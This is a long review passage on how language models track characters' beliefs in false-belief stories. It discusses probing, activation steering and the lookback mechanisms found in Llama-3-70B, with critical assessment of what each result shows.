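Both people and models were more likely to name the original place after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David goes to get the wine from the". The size of the effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for models, so language statistics could in principle explain it. A likely reason for the bias is that we tend to say "David thinks" rather than "David knows" when he may be wrong.

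Kouwenhoven and colleagues ran the same passages on 17 open-weight models and found that the word helps with false beliefs and hurts with true ones. Their results for OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, show the pattern:

| What the character believes | Last sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | "goes to get" | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
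| False belief | "thinks" | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| True belief | "goes to get" | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| True belief | "thinks" | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

When the sentence contains "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model does very well on false beliefs, but it also answers 81% of the time that David thinks the wine is in the garage when he has watched it go into the fridge. Across the 17 models, accuracy on false beliefs rose with model size, while accuracy on true beliefs fell. Instruction tuning somewhat weakened the effect of "thinks", and training for step-by-step reasoning strengthened it.

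Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo 2's public training data and found none of the scenarios. They suggest that the model learned a general association between "thinks" and being wrong, along with the typical structure of a Sally-Anne story. To test the first part, they steered the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model with the difference between activations for the "thinks" and "goes to get" versions. In the middle layers, adding this difference to "goes to get" passages improved accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true beliefs, much as the word "thinks" does.

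### When the ability appears in training

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) traces when models begin to take a character's knowledge into account. It uses copies of OLMo 2 and Pythia that the models' makers saved at intervals during training and released.

Both model size and the amount of training mattered. Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on about 300 billion tokens, stayed at chance. So did the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, though it was trained on about 4 trillion. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and only late in pretraining, after training on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. In the larger of the two, accuracy rose suddenly on false-belief passages with "goes to get" and dropped at about the same time on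 true-belief passages with "thinks". In both cases the model was naming the original place more often, so part of the apparent progress may be a growing bias towards that answer.

Rivière and colleagues then tested whether the model could follow the story's events, which it would need to do to work out who knows what. They asked the 13-billion-parameter model where the object was at the start and end, who first put it in place, and who moved it. During training, the model learned to report both places and who moved the object before it learned to answer false-belief questions, and it answered these three event questions more accurately. We would expect this order if following events supports reasoning about beliefs.

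Other results fit that account less well. The model tended to name the mover even when asked who had put the object in its original place. When asked where the mover "thinks" the object is, it favoured the original place, although this character had just moved it. It was more likely to make this mistake when the other character had a false belief. Ullman had found the same error in GPT-3.5 when he asked about Mark, the mover in his story. Further training to follow instructions improved the 13-billion-parameter model on false-belief passages with "goes to get", but the effect of "thinks" remained.

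### What right answers leave open

A model could answer questions about Anna by naming the last container mentioned in a sentence whose subject is Anna. In the keys story, this gives "drawer". If she stays and the text says "Anna watches Ben move the keys to the bag", it gives "bag". The rule is right in both the false-belief test and its usual control without tracking what Anna knows. It would fail if Ben phoned Anna to tell her about the move, but a model could learn another rule for phone calls. Ullman worried that publishing a full set of such variations would only give later models more examples to learn from.

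A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because a model that can work out what a character believes in other circumstances may fail when it misreads the scene, loses track of an object or reacts to the word "thinks".

Kosinski argued that either models that pass these tests have theory of mind, or the tests don't measure it, even in people. Ullman rejected this choice because we judge minds by the process behind their behaviour as well as by the behaviour itself. A test can therefore be informative about children, whose minds we have reason to think work like ours, but much less informative about a network trained on far more text than a child encounters. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommended ruling out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, one at a time, as researchers do with animals.

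Researchers can also look inside open-weight models for a state that represents Anna's belief, and alter it. A model that used the rule about sentence subjects would name the right container without having such a state.

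## Reading a character's belief from activations, and changing it

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, were the first to read a character's belief from a model's activations and to change the model's answers by altering those activations. They mainly studied Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters.

### The oat-milk story

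Their stories came from BigToM, a question set that Gandhi and colleagues created in 2023 by having GPT-4 fill in 200 story templates. In each story, a character wants something and forms a belief, and then an event makes that belief out of date. The last sentence states whether the character noticed the event, so changing only that sentence turns a false-belief story into a true-belief one.

In one story, a barista named Noor wants to make a cappuccino for a customer who asked for oat milk. She fills a pitcher with oat milk, but a coworker replaces it with almond milk while she is busy. Zhu and colleagues followed each version of the story with one of two statements. They labeled each combination twice, for whether the statement is true from Noor's point of view and for whether it is true for a reader who knows everything.

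| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement: the pitcher contains | For Noor | For the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | true | true |
| Yes | oat milk | false | false |
| No | almond milk | false | true |
| No | oat milk | true | false |

Noor's label is harder to predict than the reader's. The reader's label depends only on whether the statement fits what is in the pitcher at the end, but Noor's also depends on whether she saw the swap. "Almond milk" is right if she saw it and wrong if she didn't, while "oat milk" is the reverse. A linear probe only adds up evidence, so it can do better than guessing only if the model has already combined, in some way, which milk the statement names with whether Noor saw the swap.

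### Reading Noor's belief

Mistral-7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. Zhu and colleagues gave the model each story and statement without asking a question, and recorded the output of every head at the last token. For each head, they trained one linear probe per label:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(xW + b)$$

Here $x$ is the head's output, $W$ holds the probe's weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability that the statement is true.

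Probes for the reader's label were accurate on many heads, spread over all but the earliest layers. Probes for the character's label did no better than guessing on most heads, but on a group of heads in the middle layers they were over 80% accurate on examples outside their training data. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 100 random splits of the data, the best head averaged 97.8% for the reader and 78.3% for the character. The 78.3% is a fairer estimate than 80%, because the score of the best of about a thousand heads on a single split is likely to have benefited from luck.

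The best head for predicting the character's belief was about equally accurate on true-belief stories (80.7%) and false-belief stories (76.2%). A probe that had picked up the reader's view instead would have been right only on the true-belief stories. Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to predict both labels at once. The best head averaged 79.0%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four combinations.

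These labels don't separate the model's own belief from the character's. The reader's label only records what is true in the story, and nothing in the experiment links it to the model's own beliefs. The paper's title nevertheless refers to "self and others", and a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), also describes the result as a distinction between self and other.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applied similar probes to LLaVA-Next-Video, which processes video as well as text, using scenes in a simple two-dimensional grid world. Probes on many of the model's attention heads predicted the character's belief, and the paper suggests that the simplicity of the scenes made this easier.

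### Steering towards the character's view

Without steering, Mistral-7B got 95% of true-belief questions right but only 33% of false-belief ones. Each question had two options, so the model usually answered as if the characters knew about events they had missed. To change this, Zhu and colleagues chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and added a direction to their outputs while the model wrote its answer:

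$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \sum_{h} Q_\ell^h\left(\text{Att}_\ell^h(P_\ell^h x_\ell) + \alpha\,\sigma_\ell^h\,\theta_\ell^h\right)$$

$P$ maps the residual stream into head $h$'s smaller space, $\text{Att}$ gathers information from other tokens, and $Q$ maps the result back. The added term is the direction $\theta$, multiplied by the spread $\sigma$ of the head's activations along $\theta$ and by a strength $\alpha$. The table shows the results for several directions. "Both" is the share of scenarios in which the model answered both the true-belief and the false-belief versions correctly.

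| Direction added | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| True for the character | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| False for the reader | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| True for the character and false for the reader | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Changing activations along the direction for what is true for the character had almost no effect, even though probes could read the character's belief. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model represents the reader's view so strongly that it overrode the change. Another possible reason is that half of the statements labeled true for Noor are also labeled true for the reader, so this direction does not favor either answer when their views conflict. The joint direction favors Noor's answer because it represents statements that Noor believes and the reader knows to be false, and the right answer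 to a false-belief question is such a statement.

In a true-belief story, no statement fits that description, so the joint direction pushes the model the wrong way. Accuracy on these stories fell from 0.95 to 0.85, partly because more of the model's answers were not in the required format. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a similar effect with the word "thinks", which helped with false beliefs and hurt with true ones. Steering may therefore have made the model better at using what the character saw, or only more inclined to answer that the character is wrong.

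The "both" scores help to tell these apart. A model that gets only one version of a scenario right has normally given the same answer to both, whatever the character saw. The scores imply that Mistral-7B got only one version right in about 66% of scenarios before steering (0.95 + 0.33 − 2 × 0.31) and 35% afterwards, so it did become more responsive to what the character saw.

The same calculation gives a different result for the other model in the study, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. Steering raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 0.47 to 0.74 and lowered it on true beliefs from 0.73 to 0.63, while the "both" score barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.38. The share of scenarios in which the model gave the same answer to both versions rose from 46% to 61%. In this model, steering seems mostly to have increased a preference for the out-of-date answer.

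Some of Mistral's improvement also had little to do with beliefs. In one story, a cat crushes Juan's ripe tomatoes without his noticing. Before steering, the model chose the letter for the option that Juan believes they are crushed, but then wrote that he believes they are ripe. After steering, the letter matched the words. Zhu and colleagues show similar corrections for stories about a projector and a fisherman.

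### From belief to action

BigToM also asks what a character will do next. If Noor thinks the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the cappuccino. If she saw the swap, we would expect her to get more oat milk. Answering correctly takes two steps, which are to infer her belief from what she saw and then to combine that belief with what she wants:

$$P(\text{action}\mid\text{percept, desire}) = \sum_{\text{belief}} P(\text{belief}\mid\text{percept})\;P(\text{action}\mid\text{belief, desire})$$

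The 2023 models were better at inferring a character's belief than at predicting what the character would do. In the false-belief version, GPT-3.5 answered 69% of the belief questions correctly but only 19% of the action questions. Claude 2 scored 75% and 36%, and GPT-4 scored 98% and 81%. So a model could identify a character's belief and still predict that the character would act as if they knew the truth.

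Zhu and colleagues tested whether the joint direction they had found with belief questions also affected predicted actions by adding it to Mistral-7B's activations while the model answered action questions. The model's accuracy on false-belief stories rose from 0.30 to 0.40, while a random direction gave 0.31. Accuracy on true-belief stories fell slightly, from 0.92 to 0.90. DeepSeek's accuracy on false-belief stories rose from 0.48 to 0.57. In a harder task, where the model has to infer a belief from what the character does, Mistral-7B improved from 0.22 to 0.38 on false beliefs but fell from 0.91 to 0.73 on true ones.

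These gains are only weak evidence that the model predicts actions from the same state it uses to answer questions about beliefs. Mistral-7B's accuracy was still only 0.40, which is worse than guessing, and it gave the same answer to both versions in about 64% of scenarios, compared with 70% before. Zhu and colleagues added the same direction to every story, so it can't represent a specific belief such as "Noor believes there is oat milk in the pitcher". It may simply favour whichever option fits the out-of-date state, whether that option describes a belief or an action.

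The test also didn't vary what the characters want. If the customer had asked for almond milk, Noor's false belief should lead her to replace the milk instead of using it. If steering her belief in both versions produced opposite actions, that would be much stronger evidence that the model combines her belief with her desire.

Zhu and colleagues also used gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each word would change the activations, to find the parts of a story that most affected the joint direction. These included the character's desire and first action, the event that changed the situation, and whether the character saw it. This shows that words about the desire influence the direction, but not that they have the role desire has in the formula.

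A model may also represent a mental state without acting on it in its replies. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) describes a negotiation in which a model correctly inferred that its partner wanted firewood but offered water. The model made a suitable offer only when it was instructed to consider its partner's mental state.

### Twelve models and several wordings

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the probing on 12 models to find out when representations of characters' beliefs emerge. They used three sizes of Llama 2, each with and without further training for chat, and six Pythia models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, one of which had extra training to follow instructions. They probed the residual stream instead of single attention heads.

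A probe could predict the reader's label with 95% accuracy even from the smallest Pythia model. The character's label was much harder to predict and became readable only in the middle layers, with accuracy of about 80% for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and about 60% for Pythia with 12 billion. Bortoletto and colleagues think this gap arose because Llama 2 was trained on nearly seven times as much text.

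Chat training helped most in the smaller models. The best layer of the Llama 2 chat model outscored the best layer of the base model by 20 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, 11 at 13 billion and 5 at 70 billion. But Trott and colleagues found that instruction tuning had no significant effect on which of two places models preferred in false-belief stories. Both results can be right, because further training might make a belief easier to read from the activations without making the model use it to choose the next word.

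In the earliest layers, the probes did worse than guessing. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a probe learns accidental patterns in its training examples that mislead it on new ones. They found the same problem when they reproduced the work of Zhu and colleagues, whose code raised every accuracy below 50% to 50%. Some of the heads that appeared to be at chance may therefore have been below it.

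To rule out memorisation, Bortoletto and colleagues ran Hewitt and Liang's check with shuffled labels, and the probes scored at chance. They also tested probes that used only a few of the directions along which the activations vary most. These probes usually kept most of the original accuracy, so the information doesn't depend on details spread over the whole activation.

Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that the probes found structured representations of beliefs, not spurious correlations. The controls rule out memorisation, but they can't rule out a shortcut that works throughout the stories. In stories like Noor's, a simple rule always gives the right label. If the last sentence contains "not", the character believes the state mentioned first, and otherwise the one mentioned last. Shuffling the labels breaks their connection to this rule, so a probe that relied on the rule would also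 fall to chance.

To test whether the representations were robust, they changed the prompts in four ways:

- They put ten random tokens before the statement.
- They added a second statement from an unrelated story.
- They specified that the statement was about the end of the story.
- They stated the character's initial belief, such as that Noor believes there is oat milk in the pitcher.

Accuracy for the reader's label stayed high, falling only to about 95% when the prompt included an unrelated statement. For the character's label, all but the last change generally made the probes less accurate. The unrelated statement lowered accuracy in every Llama 2 model, and specifying the time did not help, although Bortoletto and colleagues had expected it to.

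Stating the initial belief raised accuracy, but it also made the task easier. If the text says that Noor believes there is oat milk in the pitcher, a model can label the false-belief version correctly by matching words. The random tokens are a better test because they leave the story and the statement unchanged, and a stable representation of Noor's belief should not depend on meaningless words placed between them.

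The layer in which a belief appears also depends on how researchers look for it. Li, Shi and Deng took activations from one copy of a model while it processed a negotiation, put them into a second copy, and asked that copy what the speakers believed, wanted and intended. The answers were best when the activations came from early layers. For one speaker's beliefs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 25.0% of the time with activations from layer 2 and 8.9% with those from layer 24, compared with 19.6% for the ordinary model. Li, Shi and Deng conclude that models encode this information mainly in early layers. But the second copy keeps processing the activations, so it may work out the beliefs from activations that hold little more than the words of the dialogue. A linear probe can't do this, which may be why it finds a character's belief only in later layers.

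### Steering with an average difference

Bortoletto and colleagues also compared Zhu and colleagues' steering method with contrastive activation addition, which steers with an average difference between activations and so needs no probes. They averaged the difference between activations for a story followed by a correct answer and the same story followed by an incorrect one. They computed this vector from belief questions, then added a multiple of it at every token the model generated in all three BigToM tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after steering.

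| Model and task | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-chat, belief | 84 → 97 | 56 → 94 | 47 → 91 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat, action | 78 → 80 | 51 → 71 | 38 → 54 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat, belief from action | 72 → 97 | 48 → 94 | 31 → 87 |
| Llama-2-70B, belief | 90 → 99 | 87 → 97 | 78 → 95 |
| Llama-2-70B, action | 93 → 94 | 52 → 80 | 48 → 73 |
| Llama-2-70B, belief from action | 73 → 94 | 53 → 92 | 32 → 83 |

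In these models, the vector improved answers to false-belief questions without lowering accuracy on true-belief ones. It also worked better than the earlier method, which raised Llama-2-13B-chat's "both" score on belief questions only from 47% to 59%. The vector raised Llama-2-70B's score on action questions from 52% to 80%, which is the result most relevant to the link between belief and action. Without steering, that model answered 87% of false-belief questions correctly but did hardly better than guessing on questions about the actions that follow from those beliefs.

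The vector comes from the difference between right and wrong answers, so it may represent being right on questions of this kind rather than the character's point of view. Bortoletto and colleagues describe it as isolating the direction for taking another agent's perspective. They also tested stories in which the event changes nothing, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes a latte, and accuracy rose in every model here too. They take this as evidence that steering does not harm other abilities, but we would also expect it from a vector that makes correct answers more likely in general.

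The results for the weakest models need particular caution. Before steering, Llama-2-7B scored 44% in every column of all three tasks, including the share of scenarios where it got both versions right. This suggests its choices depended on something about the format of the options, not on what the characters saw.

*Decomposing Theory of Mind* (Chulo and Joshi, 2025) applies the same method to Gemma-3-4B and tries to find out what the vector changes inside the model. Chulo and Joshi trained probes for 45 mental activities, such as questioning and perceiving emotions, on short first-person texts that the model itself had generated. They report that steering raised accuracy on belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%, still below the 50% that guessing between two options would give. Steering also raised the probe readings for emotional activities and lowered those for some analytical ones. They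 conclude that emotional understanding mediates the improvement, but the emotional change could accompany the improvement without causing it. To test this, they would have to block the emotional change and see whether the improvement disappeared.

### A belief, or a match between a statement and a passage?

A probe that predicts the right label may have found a belief, or only a property of the text that correlates with the label. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for deciding whether something inside a model counts as a belief. The criteria are meant for the model's own beliefs about the world, so they need some adjustment for a character's beliefs.

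**Accuracy** means that the decoded beliefs are mostly right on questions where we expect the model to be right. For a character, the right belief is the one that someone who saw the same events would hold, even if it is false in the story. The probes on Mistral-7B and the larger Llama 2 models do fairly well by this standard. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that accuracy alone is not enough because other properties often coincide with truth in the test data. Probes they had tested earlier were over 80% accurate on simple facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", but accuracy fell to 40–60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

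**Coherence** means that the decoded beliefs fit together. If a probe finds that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, it should also find that she believes it does not contain almond milk, and rewording a statement should not change the result. The probe should also handle combinations, such as the belief that the pitcher contains oat milk and the customer wants oat milk. The probing sets made from BigToM pair each story with only two alternative statements, so they don't test this. The effect of random tokens is a bad sign, because they should not matter to Noor's belief but affected how well a probe could read it.

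**Uniformity** means the same representation works across different subjects. The evidence here is more encouraging. Zhu and colleagues tested their method on ToMi, an older question set with very different stories. In one story, Evelyn leaves the cellar and Owen then moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope. The story has no sentence about Evelyn not seeing this, so the rule about the word "not" would fail. The heads that worked best on one question set also tended to work best on the other (correlation 0.86), although the directions were only moderately similar. Adding the joint direction from BigToM raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0%, and its overall accuracy from 66.0% to 67.9%. A general preference for an object's first location could explain part of this gain.

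**Use** means that the model relies on the representation as it would rely on a belief. Steering provides some evidence of this, most clearly in Mistral-7B, where steering along the joint direction made the model more responsive to what the character saw and left scores on unrelated tests of knowledge and grammar almost unchanged. But Herrmann and Levinstein note that use is hard to test without knowing what else shapes the output. For Noor, use would mean that changing the model's representation of her belief affects her predicted action in a way that depends on what she wants.

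Large models may meet these criteria better for their own beliefs about the world. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, found strong accuracy, reliable effects from steering, moderate coherence, and uniform directions when they trained the probes on varied data. They argue that models can have beliefs under some philosophical accounts. But the directions they studied distinguish true from false, so they are closer to the reader's label than to Noor's.

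Even a probe for truth may respond to how well a statement fits the text before it. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested truth probes on statements that followed related sentences. Some statements described pictures that the models could not see, such as "The children are wet" after a description of four children playing in water. Such a statement can be true only in the sense that it fits the description, yet the best probe on Llama-2-7B was 94% accurate. Unrelated sentences or random characters also shifted the readings of probes trained without preceding sentences, often about as much as relevant sentences did. When the training included preceding sentences, irrelevant text had roughly 40% to 80% as much effect as relevant sentences.

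They also found evidence that models use these directions to draw conclusions. When they moved Llama-2-13B's activations at an earlier sentence towards "false", the probe's reading fell by about ten percentage points for a later statement that the sentence implied, and rose for statements that it contradicted.

Matching the statement to the passage is not a problem for the reader's label, because what is true in a story is largely what the passage says. For Noor's label, the statement has to match only the part of the story she knows about. A model that can work out this match has done much of what tracking her belief requires.

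However, all the probes in these BigToM experiments read activations at the end of a statement that supplies the content of the belief, and they output only "true" or "false". The model could therefore process the whole story without representing what Noor thinks is in the pitcher, and compare the story with the statement only when it reaches the statement. To show that the model had stored her belief, researchers would need to find "oat milk" in the activations as what Noor believes, replace it with another kind of milk, and see whether the model's answers about her change to match.

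## How a model works out a belief from what the character saw

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., ICLR 2026) traces how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model, gets from a short story to a one-word answer about what a character believes. The model had to name the content of the belief itself, whereas the BigToM probes only classified a statement supplied to them.

### Bob, Carla and two drinks

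BigToM was unsuitable for most of this work because some of its stories stop making sense when one detail changes. If someone opens a gate and a flood follows, the story can't continue the same way with the gate shut. Prakash and colleagues therefore wrote a simpler set of stories, CausalToM, in which two characters each fill one container. For example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The names, containers and contents vary independently.

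In the no-visibility version, the story doesn't mention who saw what. The explicit-visibility version adds sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" and "Carla cannot observe Bob's actions". The prompt also gives the model rules. Characters form beliefs only about actions that they perform or can observe, and the right answer is "unknown" if a character has no belief about the container. The right answers for Bob are then:

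| Question | No visibility | Bob can observe Carla |
|---|---|---|
| What does Bob believe the bottle contains? | beer | beer |
| What does Bob believe the cup contains? | unknown | coffee |

Only three of the 15 open-weight models tested were right more than 80% of the time both with and without visibility sentences in the story. They were Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 95% without the visibility sentences and 92% with them, while Gemma-3-27B scored 53% and 39%. Every model except Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct did worse when the story included visibility sentences.

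Prakash and colleagues studied the three successful models, mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and each experiment used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly. Their account therefore describes how these models succeed but can't explain why others fail.

### What a lookback is

In a lookback, the model doesn't send a fact straight to the end of the text. It puts copies of one mark in two places and later uses the match between them to fetch the fact. Carla's ordering ID, which records that she is the second character, can serve as an example:

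- The source is the original mark, at the token "Carla".
- The address is a copy of the mark at an earlier token where the model has stored something useful, here "coffee".
- The payload is the information stored next to the address.
- The pointer is a copy of the mark at a later token that needs the payload, here the colon after "Answer", which is the last token of the prompt.

Attention connects the two copies. The pointer supplies the query and the address supplies the key. If the query and key match, attention moves the payload to the later token. The copies don't have to be identical, as long as they produce a matching query and key.

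### From the story to the answer

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model finds the answer in five steps:

1. It gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID. Bob, the bottle and the beer each come first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee come second.
2. It copies the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup to "coffee", where they form an address. The payload is coffee's own ordering ID, which means "second drink". It does the same for Bob, the bottle and the beer.
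3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their ordering IDs to the final token as pointers.
4. The pointers match the address at "coffee", so the final token receives "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
5. "Second drink" now acts as a pointer. It matches the same ordering ID at "coffee", and this time the payload is the word itself. This is the answer lookback.

The payload of the binding lookback is thus the pointer of the answer lookback. The table shows the layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct in which swapping each piece of information had the predicted effect.

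| Tokens | Information | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and containers in the story | Their ordering IDs | 20–34 |
| Drinks in the story | The address and the drink's ordering ID | 33–38 |
| Final token | The ordering ID of the answer | 34–52 |
| Final token | The answer itself | after 56 |

The answer lookback therefore takes place between layers 52 and 56. By then, the final token has encoded the answer's position in the order for almost 20 layers, but not the answer word itself.

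### An answer that neither run would give

The most convincing evidence for this account comes from an interchange intervention at the prompt's final token, a colon. In the coffee story, Bob fills the bottle with beer, then Carla fills the cup with coffee. In the tea story, Carla first fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with water. Both prompts ask what Carla believes the cup contains, so the correct answers are "coffee" and "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the activation at the final colon from the tea story into the run on the coffee story.

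| Layer of the copied activation | Answer about the coffee story |
|---|---|
| No swap | coffee |
| 34–52 | beer |
| After 56 | tea |

After layer 56, the copied activation contains the word "tea", so the model says "tea", as it did in all 80 cases. The answer "beer" is more surprising, because it is wrong for the coffee story and the tea story doesn't mention beer. A copied word can't explain it, and damage to the activation would be unlikely to produce the same error so consistently. We would expect "beer" if the activation held a pointer to the first drink, which is Carla's drink in the tea story and Bob's beer in the coffee story.

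These swaps replaced the whole activation, so they don't depend on a trained search, which can create the effect it appears to find. Prakash and colleagues also looked for smaller subspaces by finding the main directions along which the activations vary and training a mask to keep only those needed for the predicted answer. Swapping just those directions also changed the answer to "beer" in the middle layers and to "tea" in the late ones.

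### Swapping the marks in the story

If the account is right, the activation at each drink should record who filled the container and which container it was. To check this, Prakash and colleagues reversed the order of the two sentences about Bob and Carla, then copied the activations at "beer" and "coffee" from the reversed story to the same words in the original. This swapped the two drinks' addresses without moving the words, so "beer" now had the address of the second character and second container. The question still pointed to that address, and the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably in layers 33 to 38.

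To locate the source, they copied the activations at the characters and containers from the tea story, where Carla and the cup come first. This alone rarely changed the answer, because both the address at "coffee" and the pointer at the end received the new marks and still matched. When they also kept the drinks' activations at their original values, only the pointer changed, and the model answered "beer" for swaps in layers 20 to 34. Feng and Steinhardt had used the same logic when they swapped the marks on both names and countries.

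Another experiment tested whether the character matters separately from the container. When a question asks about one character and the other character's container, the correct answer is "unknown". Swapping only the two characters' ordering IDs made the model name the drink instead. So the model uses the character's ordering ID as well as the container's, even though the container alone would be enough to identify its actual contents.

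In an earlier version of the paper, Prakash and colleagues reported subspaces of 14 dimensions for the marks at the drinks and 167 for those at the characters and containers.

Whether the marks work by matching queries to keys is less certain. Prakash and colleagues found that attention heads in the later layers have query weights aligned with the pointer's subspace, which fits the lookback account but doesn't test it directly. Oh and Demberg tested for the match directly in their work on swapped boxes and didn't find it in two Llama 3 models. Those models were much smaller and had a different task, so the result doesn't refute the account, but it shows that models may carry bindings in other ways.

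### When one character can see the other

If Bob can observe Carla, the model should say "coffee" when asked what he believes the cup contains. But the address at "coffee" holds Carla's ordering ID, so a binding lookback for Bob and the cup would not find it. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model also uses a visibility lookback. While reading the sentences about who can observe whom, the model creates a visibility ID that marks the relation between the observer and the person observed. One copy stays at those sentences as an address, and another goes to the question tokens as a pointer. When the two match, the model brings information about the person observed to the question tokens.

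In an example from the conference slides *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, by Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, Karen fills a flute with soda, Max fills a jar with coffee, and neither can observe the other. When asked what Karen believes the jar contains, the model should say "unknown". In a second story, Carla fills a cup with tea, Bob fills a bottle with water, and Carla can observe Bob. Replacing the activations at the sentences about who can observe whom in Karen's story with those from Carla's story should change the answer to "coffee".

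The swap worked when the copied activations came from layers 10 to 23. Coffee appears only in Karen's story, so the activations didn't supply the drink. They also came from sentences about Carla and Bob, so they must have held something more abstract, such as "the first character sees the second". The swap probably failed before layer 10 because the activations there still held mostly the words, and a sentence about Carla contains no information about Karen.

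Prakash and colleagues then compared three swaps:

| Activations replaced | Layers in which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Visibility sentences only | 10–23 |
| Question and answer tokens only | after 31 |
| Both | from 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, replacing the activations for only the visibility sentences or only the question is not enough to change the model's answer. The proposed explanation is that the pointer and address no longer match. If only the visibility sentences change, the question still holds the old pointer, and if only the question changes, the visibility sentences still hold the old address. This result fits a lookback but isn't conclusive, because replacing only one part could also fail if several attention heads copied the information to the question at different layers. Replacing both parts replaces everything after the story, so we would expect it to work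 under almost any explanation.

### What the payload contains

The content of the visibility lookback's payload is only partly known. Prakash and colleagues investigated it by blocking the second visibility sentence's attention to earlier sentences, then restoring that attention one layer at a time. The visibility swap became less effective when they blocked attention to the first visibility sentence, the story sentence about the observed character, or both. They attribute some of this loss to the early layers, where the second visibility sentence has to collect the two characters' ordering IDs. But the effect persisted after layer 15, when the model has already formed those IDs, so the sentence must also collect something else.

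Their best guess is that the payload is the observed character's ordering ID. If Bob observes Carla, the model would use her ordering ID to look up the drink in her cup. But they acknowledge that two characters are too few to establish this. The payload could instead be a simple signal that Bob knows about the other container. Because each container has only one drink, the model could then find the answer from the container alone.

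A third character would help separate these possibilities. If Bob can observe Carla but not Dan, a simple signal that Bob knows about others' actions would lead the model to treat him as knowing Dan's drink as well as Carla's, while Carla's ordering ID would supply only hers. However, when Prakash and colleagues added a third character, container and drink, none of the three models reliably solved the version with visibility sentences. All three solved the no-visibility version, and in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the binding and answer lookbacks worked as before.

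The models may need other cues when a story has many characters, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that order of mention becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list.

### Binding or belief?

When the characters can't see each other, "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" has the same answer as "What did Bob put in the bottle?", so the model only needs to know which drink goes with Bob and the bottle. The binding and answer lookbacks are good evidence of how it connects a character, an object and a drink in a text, but not yet of how it represents a belief. The experiments also don't explain how it arrives at "unknown". In Prakash and colleagues' pseudocode, the model compares the pointers with the two addresses and returns the matching drink, but there is no step for when neither address matches.

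Bob and Carla perform the same actions in both versions, and the question is the same, but the visibility sentences change whether Bob could see Carla, and so whether he believes there is coffee in the cup. To track beliefs, a model must at least take into account what a character could perceive. The test is limited, though, because the story states who can observe whom and the prompt states that observing an action produces a belief. The model only has to apply that rule, without working out for itself that someone who leaves the room will miss what happens there.

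CausalToM also has no false beliefs, because each container receives one drink and a character either knows what it contains or has no belief about it. In the keys story, the keys have two locations, one from Anna's action and one from Ben's. If the model binds Anna, the keys and the drawer together, and likewise Ben, the keys and the bag, a binding lookback for Anna and the keys would return "drawer". This is the right answer, and the model would need no special mechanism for false beliefs to reach it.

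If Anna watches Ben, both locations are linked to her, and the model has to use the later one. CausalToM never requires this, so it can't show whether the visibility lookback replaces an old belief or only adds a belief where there was none.

### The check on BigToM

BigToM contains false beliefs. Prakash and colleagues ran some of the same experiments on its stories with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and found similar effects in similar layers.

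| Swap | CausalToM | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer to the answer, at the final token | 34–52 | 33–51 |
| The answer itself, at the final token | after 56 | after 59 |
| Visibility sentence only | 10–23 | up to 17 |
| Question only | after 31 | after 26 |

One of the pointer swaps used Noor's story, where the right answer was "almond milk", the second state mentioned. The other text was unrelated, and its answer, "thrilling plot", was the first state mentioned. Copying the middle-layer activation at the final token from the other text into Noor's story made the model answer "oat milk", the first state in that story. As with Bob's beer, neither text alone would have led to this answer.

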